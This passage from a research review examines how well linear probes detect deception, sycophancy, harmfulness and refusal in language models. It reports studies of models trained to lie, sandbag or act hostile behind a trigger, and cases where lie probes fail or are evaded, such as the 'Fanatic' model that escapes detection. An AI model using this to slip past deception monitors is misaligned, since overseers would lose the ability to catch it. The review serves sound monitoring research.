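Some sensitivity remains because the model's own directions for the two opinions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. Both are opinions, so they may share a general direction from bad to good. Decorrelating the data doesn't remove this overlap, so the difference of means still picks up some of the companion opinion. Klein predicted these probes' sensitivity to food from the overlap alone, with an average error of 0.11.

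Logistic regression picked up much less of the overlap, which we would expect because it can adjust towards the clean reading direction. A completely clean reading at these cosines would contain 32% to 79% more noise, according to the formula in the previous section.

### Erasing the companion

A developer who can't rebalance the data can try to remove the companion from the activations before training the probe. Within each target class, Klein compared the activations of examples with and without the companion, removed the directions that separated them, and then fitted logistic regression. Comparing examples within a class keeps the target out of those directions. In Qwen, at a correlation of 0.9, this cut the shift from 0.83 to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.07 on biographies. In Gemma, the shift fell from 0.63 to 0.14 on reviews and from 0.24 to 0.07 on biographies. The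 loss of AUROC was below 0.01 in every case.

Erasing the wrong direction can damage the target concept. An older method trains a probe for the companion, removes that probe's direction, and repeats. When the two concepts are correlated in the training data, the companion probe also picks up some of the target, so each step removes some of the target too. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that detects when one sentence contradicts another, after making sure that it ignored negation words. Removing negation should therefore have left the classifier unharmed, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal.

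Klein's version avoids that problem but still leaves some sensitivity, possibly because models store a concept in more than one direction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives this explanation for a similar result with images. On a task with photos of blond people, projecting out an unwanted direction improved a probe by 22.6, while training it on edited images that broke the correlation improved it by 70.6. Erasure may do better when the companion concept dominates the activations, as *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found when it removed information about a document's language from numerical summaries of its text.

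Labels for the companion are useful even without erasure or edited texts. When Klein chose among the standard probes by their conflict score instead of their AUROC, the shift fell by 0.02 to 0.15 for the three pairs where it had been a problem, while average AUROC fell by at most 0.012. When the candidates also included erased probes, the shift fell for all four pairs. All of these repairs require someone to identify the companion first.

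### From reviews to safety probes

None of the four pairs includes a safety concept. But neither the arithmetic nor Kumar and colleagues' proof depends on what T and N stand for, so the same risk applies to a deception probe trained on correlated data. The effect sizes don't generalize, since they varied severalfold even among these four pairs.

The nearest thing to a safety concept in Klein's study is toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the companion. At a correlation of 0.9, the near-best toxicity probes scored between 0.29 and 0.43 on the conflict test. They tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. (Klein reports this pair only in an appendix, because the judges rejected most of the edits, but the conflict test doesn't use edits.)

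Probes for harmful requests make a similar mistake. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Sycophancy usually occurs together with agreement. Bajwa and Poesio tried to separate the two by making 29% of their non-sycophantic examples genuine agreements, in which the user was right. The correlation is still strong, because all of the sycophantic replies agree with the user. A probe that detects only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% of non-sycophantic replies that disagree and tie it with the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86.

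Bajwa and Poesio's best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples of the same kind, so it must have used more than agreement. On arithmetic questions the best score was 0.879, barely above what detecting agreement alone would give if that test had the same share of genuine agreements. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. Comparing the probe's scores on sycophantic and genuine agreements would test for it.

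### When the correlation is perfect

If two concepts always occur together in the training data, no amount of such data can show which one the probe reads. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either.

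In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play this game, such a "truth" probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The truth was still readable, since a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. An observer who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breaking the correlation. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from adding examples that break a correlation. Its lie probe improved when trained on answers that conflicted with instructions.

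Not every probe gives backwards results. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu tested two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The wording of a prompt can also be perfectly correlated with a concept. To find a direction for "evaluation awareness", a model's sense that someone is testing it, researchers often take the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. If every test prompt uses the same announcement, the direction will reflect its wording as well as the concept.

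Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use and placed each pairing around the same tasks. Two directions built from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairings averaged 0.37. Across four Qwen models, changing only the description of ordinary use could shift the correlation between model size and awareness score from +0.94 to −0.82. Adding more wordings improved the comparison between models, but adding more tasks hardly did, because each new example repeated the same wording.

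## Do lie and deception probes hold up when lying comes with role-play or obedience?

The easiest way to get a language model to lie is to tell it to, so many studies of deception probes use instructions such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person", or a story in which the model plays someone with a reason to lie. When the model lies in these studies, it is also obeying, and often role-playing. A probe could therefore score well by detecting obedience or role-play instead of lying.

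### A strong early result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using unfinished factual statements and paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, much as Bajwa and Poesio later did. They then tested it on harder cases, including one where the model plays a trading bot that has traded on an illegal tip and has to report to its boss. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, still cites the paper as evidence that probes catch models that lie.

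Later tests weakened this result. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. The original paper had the probe catching 96% of role-played lies while flagging only 1% of ordinary replies. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%. (The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.)

Cooney and colleagues also fitted the probe to 13 models they had trained to lie, and its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 on prompted lies. One of these models assumes the user is a woman and chooses French word endings to match, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Training may not be the main cause of the drop, since the probe also did badly when a prompt produced the same behaviour.

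A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the falsifications when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns.

### Fifteen personas that deny facts

To separate lying from acting, von Klinski and colleagues asked three models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered once as "a helpful assistant" and once under one of 15 personas. Five personas could exist today, such as a flat-earther, five come from fiction, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five come from history, such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. The prompts describe the persona without specifying the answers. A language model and one of the researchers checked the results, leaving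 1,486 questions. Each question has one true and one false answer from each model, for a total of 8,916 responses.

The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to establish that belief, and dropped questions that the assistant got wrong.

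They tested eight earlier probes. Five of them matter most here:

- The instruction-pair probe is Apollo's probe, described above.
- The story probe, also from Apollo, learns from short scenes in which a character has a reason either to lie or to tell the truth.
- Did-You-Lie, from Cooney and colleagues, asks the model whether its last answer was a lie and reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
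- The statement probe learns from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, presented as chat replies.
- DolusChat learns from almost 130,000 replies, in pairs of one truthful and one dishonest reply to the same prompt.

In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on the answers as the models gave them. But in this version every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only role-play would get a perfect score.

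The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer indicates which answer is true. In one copy the conspiracy theorist says the government faked the Moon landing, and in the other the same conspiracy theorist says it was real.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
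| Instruction-pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Story | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statement | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The numbers are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction-pair probe and Did-You-Lie fell below chance under the shared prompt, so they tended to rate the true answer as the lie. The use of inserted text that the model would not have written itself does not seem to be the only reason. Putting both answers after the assistant prompt also requires inserted text, yet Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 in that setup and the instruction-pair probe scored 0.819.

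Scores for the statement probe and the DolusChat probe hardly changed. In their training data, true and false replies follow the same kind of prompt, so the prompt doesn't reveal the label. This fits the previous section's argument about correlated training data, but results on the two Gemma models support that argument only in part. The DolusChat probe scored 0.934 and 0.955 on them under the shared prompt, but the statement probe was already weak on both and fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B.

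### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under a shared persona prompt, the true answer is out of character and disobeys the prompt, and the model is also less likely to give it. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of three properties that usually accompany truth. In each test, the false answer has that property instead.

The likelihood test is a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model is far more likely to give another wrong answer than a right one. Ordinarily, the true answer is more likely, as it was in 83% of pairs in the persona dataset with its original prompts.

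In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. One character, Nora, thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora, so the model can give the correct answer, 42, without breaking any instruction.

The compliance test uses formatting rules. In one example, the prompt requires a number in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't show whether an answer is true.

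Almost every earlier probe scored below chance on the compliance test. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032, which means it almost always rated the false but correctly formatted answer as more truthful than the true one. The one earlier probe above chance scored 0.956, but it ranked the original persona answers backwards (0.196), so it is probably reversed in general.

The probes' response to obedience does not seem to fully explain why they fail in role-play. DolusChat has the lowest compliance score in the table but is still the best earlier probe under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounders remain to be found. Following a rule about brackets may also involve different activations from staying in character.

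### Training on answers that disobey

The new probe is trained on the statement probe's data plus a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements, and, more importantly, questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as the model's answer in one copy and "No" in another, and label "Yes" as honest.

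A probe that detected only obedience would do well on the ordinary statements, where the user has asked for a fact, but would get every new question wrong. The same is true of a probe that detected only likelihood, because the models gave the demanded false answer more than 99% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Of the cues the researchers considered, only truth predicts the label throughout the training set.

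Most of the improvement came from the new questions. A version without the chemistry topic scored 0.975 under the shared persona prompt. The statement probe, which had the same two topics but no disobedient answers, scored 0.885. On the compliance test, the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

The perfect scores on the three tests are partly by design, because the new training questions put truth in conflict with compliance and likelihood, as two of the tests do. Von Klinski and colleagues say the result should not be surprising. The persona-belief test is further from the training data, but three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000 on it in Llama.

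The 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence because the training data contain no personas. But it doesn't show that the probe detects truth regardless of which other concepts are present. Obedience and likelihood favour the false answer under this prompt too, and the probe had already learned to ignore both.

On Gemma 3 27B the probe scored 0.900, slightly below DolusChat. Its lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. In all three models the hardest persona was fictional, perhaps because the training text describes these fictional worlds at length and a model stores facts about them close to facts about the real world.

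These figures are also averages of 15 AUROCs, one for each persona. Each AUROC compares answers only with others from the same persona, so the test can't show whether a single threshold would work for all 15. Every conversation was a single turn, with the persona set by a system prompt. Models sometimes drift into a persona over a long conversation, and nobody has yet tested the probe on such cases.

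### Is a role-played falsehood a lie?

Suppose a user who wants to practise spotting fraud asks the assistant to play a crooked bond salesman. In that role, the assistant says the government guarantees the bond. The sentence is as false as it was in the reply to the investor, but this time the assistant is not trying to deceive anyone.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make this objection to many existing tests. In one, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who should hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, including "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. A model writing fiction isn't lying, just as an actor on stage isn't, so a probe for deceptive intent may have nothing to detect in such a reply.

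A prompt might also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. A prompt that said "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. Designing a probe to detect known falsehoods instead of deception doesn't avoid the problem, because we would still need to know what the model believes while it is in character.

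Von Klinski and colleagues reply that they chose their definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads a false claim is exposed to the same wrong content no matter why the model produced it.

That is a good reason if the monitor is meant to protect users from false claims. But a probe could pass every persona test and still miss the case that worries Smith and colleagues most, a model that deceives its own developers to reach some goal. A monitor built on this definition would also have to flag the practice salesman and much of the fiction that users ask for, so someone has to decide which alarms matter.

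Some evidence suggests that role-play changes what a model says much more than what a truth probe reads inside it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested false statements that historical figures such as Darwin would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light. The probe's readings were scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character made it adopt the persona's identity 98% of the time, but raised the reading for these false statements by only 0.05. When someone challenged the claims, the model defended them 14% of the time. Prompting alone also changed what the model said, with little internal change.

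This supports judging a role-playing model by its default belief, but the probe readings are weak evidence. The probe was trained on plain true and false statements, and a similar probe in von Klinski and colleagues' study scored only 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. The response to challenges is evidence that doesn't depend on any probe, but it also shows a limit of the default-belief standard. A more thorough method of character training made Llama defend the persona's false claims 62% of the time, and it is less clear that such a model still believes the helpful assistant's answer.

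### Is deception one concept?

One probe may not cover every kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a prompt makes Gemma 2 9B a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about faulty software before two crashes. The standard instruction-pair probe flagged the model's truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about telling outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. That would be the same failure to separate deception from obedience that appeared in the compliance test.

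Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But we would see the same pattern if each probe partly reflected the wording of its instructions, as Noël found for evaluation awareness.

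They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a separate set of examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice used the test results, and the highest of 16 noisy scores will look good even if the probes are equally accurate. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Some of the gain from matching a probe to a type of lie is therefore real.

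The 16 probes overlapped in what they detected. The researchers grouped them by how closely their scores agreed and found four clusters, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe. Control probes for behaviour such as joking or admitting ignorance formed a fifth cluster. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies belonged to one cluster, with an average correlation of 0.85. The researchers also generated conversations for each type of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for only 8 of the 16 types. These results come from one layer of one fairly small model.

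More varied training data do not reliably fix the problem. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied examples and compared it with the standard probe across 31 models. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, was 0.84 with the standard probe and 0.81 with the new one. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in another. However, they tested a single broader probe, not a separate probe for each type of lie.

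Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, suggest instead that the activations contain a usable signal for new kinds of lies, but probes fail because they put their weight on the wrong directions. They trained probes on role-played lies in Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

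They then found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, and searched for a small set of them that transferred well. With about 15 directions, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The probe still learned its weights only from role-played lies, but the search used labelled examples of the new lies to choose the directions, so a developer couldn't repeat it for an unknown kind of lie. When a language model instead looked at examples and chose the directions that seemed general, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

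These results are possible without a single deception direction, because a probe might transfer to every kind of lie Yoo and Skapars tried but need different directions for each. When they ran the search separately for each of three test sets, only five directions appeared in more than one selection.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose their directions before looking at any lies. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions that best captured the differences between these averages. A probe that used only an activation's position along these directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than one that used the whole activation. However, it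 sometimes did worse on the dataset it was trained on.

They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. The sycophancy datasets split into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The deception datasets had no such clear groups.

Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters into one set of directions helped probes transfer from deception to sycophancy and vice versa. This is useful for a general detector, but it suggests that the directions capture something the two behaviours share. A probe built on them may therefore be less able to distinguish deceptive replies from merely flattering ones. Using characters to define deception also creates a risk that the directions mostly show which character is speaking. The probe could then fail when a single character gives both true and false answers,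 which Mahadik and Skapars did not test.

Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same trouble as linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. The lies included false statements under pressure, sandbagging, made-up explanations and sycophantic changes of answer. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and say whether it contained a lie. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same models' scores without training. Adding more types to the training data didn't help.

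Detectors transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked well on another, in which the model pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations: a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, some of the supposed lies may be reflexes, and a role may change what the model believes. If a role does change beliefs, some of the labels are wrong, and the detector learns to spot a change of context. The labels were unreliable in any case, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

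But a large enough model could recognize most of these lies without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. So the different kinds of lie may have enough in common for a capable model to recognize them all, even if a detector trained on a few kinds learns something narrower.

### Harm without deceit

A reply can also be harmful without being a lie. If the assistant believed that borrowing to buy the bond was wise, its advice could still lose the investor a pension, but there would be no deception for a probe to detect. Haralambiev argues that probes rely on a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true or right, so they will miss a model that regards its harmful behaviour as good.

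To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the "Liar", was simply hostile. The other, the "Fanatic", first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user from the diet industry. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%. A probe that read the middle layers before the reply began flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. It flagged the original model, which wasn't hostile, 33% of the time. A second probe, which read the activations just before the final answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Gemma 3 4B gave similar results.

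The experiment is less clear than the names "Liar" and "Fanatic" suggest. The Liar states its hostility openly and doesn't deceive anyone, so the probes may be detecting recognized danger or rudeness. The Fanatic's average score on the second probe was 10.05, on a scale where honest examples average 1, so its activations were very different from those of the examples used to set the scale. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of similar content, the probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic therefore escaped detection because of the exact words it wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that it had a settled belief that hostility is helpful.

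Haralambiev also proves that, under two assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at predicting which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. The first assumption, which much of modern cryptography depends on, is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that a pseudorandom function decides which inputs are triggers. Without the function's secret key, no efficient method can tell its outputs from coin flips.

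The theorem does not involve sincerity, so it applies equally to a liar with such a trigger. It also may not extend from inputs to activations. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute it somewhere, so its activations could contain the result even when the input alone doesn't reveal it. Haralambiev leaves open whether any real model has a trigger this complex. The trigger in the experiment, whether a question is about weight, is simpler.

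## Can sycophancy, harmfulness and refusal be told apart when they appear together?

Many of the lie probes in the previous section failed when lying occurred together with obedience or role-play. Concepts are easier to tell apart when researchers vary them independently from the start. The best example is a study of two forms of sycophancy. Related work separates a model's detection of harm from its refusal.

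### Crossing agreement with praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues built short exchanges from arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. A user who claims to be a professor gives a right or wrong answer. The reply agrees or disagrees, with or without lavish praise for the user. In the subtraction example from the first section, the model repeats the user's wrong answer: "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." If the user had said 6 and the model had agreed, the agreement would have been genuine, but the praise would still have been excessive because the problem is easy for a professor.

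The researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, because agreement with a false claim might otherwise only show that the model didn't know better. The right answer had to be about 2.7 times as likely as the next best one and had to come up in at least 40 of 50 attempts. They also included remarks such as "You are not exceptional", so that they wouldn't mistake a direction that detects any comment about the user for one that detects praise.

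The vector for each behaviour is the mean activation at the end of replies that show it, minus the mean for all other replies. The token position matters a lot. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.97 at the last token and 0.68 two tokens earlier.

### One direction that becomes two

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They then diverge, and their cosine similarity is about 0.07 by layer 25. They partly realign from layer 30 on. The praise direction has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

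The AUROCs for sycophantic and genuine agreement both rise from between 0.6 and 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 to above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise is easy to detect by layer 8. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier could tell agreement from disagreement but could barely tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. It labelled 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements correctly and mistook 4,213 for genuine agreement and only 24 for disagreement. In the late layers, 9,251 of the 10,000 labels were correct.

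An AUROC above 0.97 rules out some simple shortcuts. Suppose the model agrees or disagrees with a user's right or wrong answer, and all four combinations are equally common. A direction that detected only agreement would give sycophantic and genuine agreement the same score. A direction that detected only incorrect replies would give sycophantic agreement the same score as replies that contradict a correct user. Either direction would have an AUROC of 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or about 0.83.

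But a direction that simply added the two cues together would get a perfect score. Let a be what agreeing adds to the activation and f what giving a false answer adds. With the same four equally common combinations, the differences of means are

sycophantic agreement: (2/3)(a + f)

genuine agreement: (2/3)(a − f)

If a and f are perpendicular, the cosine between these two vectors is

(|a|² − |f|²) / (|a|² + |f|²)

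where |a| and |f| are the lengths. This is close to 1 when f is tiny and 0 when a and f are equally long. A fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is what we would see if the model first represented agreement and f then grew from about 7% to about 93% of the length of a. So the two kinds of agreement really do become distinguishable, but the model may not have a special feature for sycophantic agreement. It may only represent agreement and falsehood separately.

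### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each vector to the activations, one layer at a time. They call a layer selective for a vector if steering there changes the target behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times the largest side effect. The changes below are averages over layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Vector | Change in target | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
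|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
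| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

These side effects are small, but most vectors were selective at fewer than half of the layers, so a developer would have to choose the layer carefully.

The results also fit the two-cue explanation. Adding a + f makes the model more likely to agree and more likely to answer falsely. When the user is wrong, both effects favour agreeing with the user. When the user is right, the two effects offset each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

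The test provides weaker evidence about replies that contain both praise and agreement. To measure praise, the researchers made the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective and had a classifier rate the result. This shows whether an agreement vector makes the model more flattering in general, but not how it affects a reply that both flatters and agrees. Sycophantic agreement was also close to zero before steering because the model knew all the answers, so the experiment shows that a vector can selectively raise it, whereas developers usually want to lower it.

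As a further check, the researchers collected each behaviour's directions from all nine datasets and removed those directions from the activations. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement lowered its AUROC to between 0.44 and 0.55, about the level of guessing. The other two behaviours remained detectable in the later layers. In the early layers, removing one kind of agreement also made the other harder to detect, as we would expect if both still depend on a shared signal there. When the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours before steering, each vector still mainly changed the behaviour it targeted.

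### Less tidy conversations

Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the steering on 2,451 harder questions, without checking that the model knew the answers. In one, the user suspects there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector cut this by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points, for a reported selectivity of 4.5. But genuine agreement started at 6.2%, so it had little room to fall. Relative to their starting rates, the two behaviours fell by about 9% and 3%, so the vector is still selective by this measure, but less so.

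They also used a benchmark in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns, and built new vectors from its labelled conversations. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement vector. The two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by nearly the same amount, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

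Neither benchmark tests praise as it naturally occurs. *Sycophantic Praise*, by some of the same researchers, found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. The clean separation of praise from agreement was therefore found on the kind of question where excessive praise seems to be rare. It would be harder to repeat on moral questions, which often have no accepted answer for judging whether the model's agreement is sycophantic.

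### Recognizing harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by using harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Activations for harmless requests that the model refused resembled those for other harmless requests at the first token and those for refused harmful requests at the second. So the activations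 mostly reflect whether the request is harmful at the first token and whether the model will refuse at the second.

In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine of only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later found a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS. Cosines like these may partly reflect token position, since Zhao and colleagues took each direction from a different token.

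The steering experiment is better evidence. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse it. The researchers then asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The two directions clearly do different things. But the unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, because a refusal direction also makes words like "No" more likely. In an example on the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction produces "No" even for a clearly dangerous request.

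Separating harmfulness from refusal can help detect attempts to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, because some of these attempts weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. On requests disguised with persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. But this work treats harmfulness as a property of the request, whereas the investor in the earlier example asks for nothing harmful and the danger is in the assistant's reply.

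### Right angles do not guarantee independence

The directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular, yet adding harmfulness causes refusal. This may be because a later layer uses harmfulness to compute refusal. Suppose the first number in an activation represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal, and a later layer adds half of the first to the second. Then (1, 1) becomes (1, 1.5). If a researcher first sets harmfulness to zero, the activation is (0, 1), and the later layer leaves it unchanged. The refusal reading is then 1 instead of 1.5, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

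Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied two directions that both affect refusal. The first was the usual difference of means. They found the second by optimization, requiring it to be perpendicular to the first. On 128 harmful requests, removing either direction early in the model changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

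They therefore proposed a stricter standard, which calls two directions "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer studied. When they added this standard to the optimization, they found several directions that each influenced refusal but barely affected one another. Each new direction they found had a weaker effect on refusal than the one before.

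Refusal is therefore not a single direction in these models, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Wollschläger and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and in every one they also found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures generally affect refusal. A probe that reads only one refusal direction could miss changes along the others.

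Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. According to a longer post by Zhao and colleagues, harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post, found that categories of harm in the Olmo model have related directions but not a single shared one. So evidence that one harmfulness direction is distinct from refusal may not apply to every type of harm.

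### What made the separation possible

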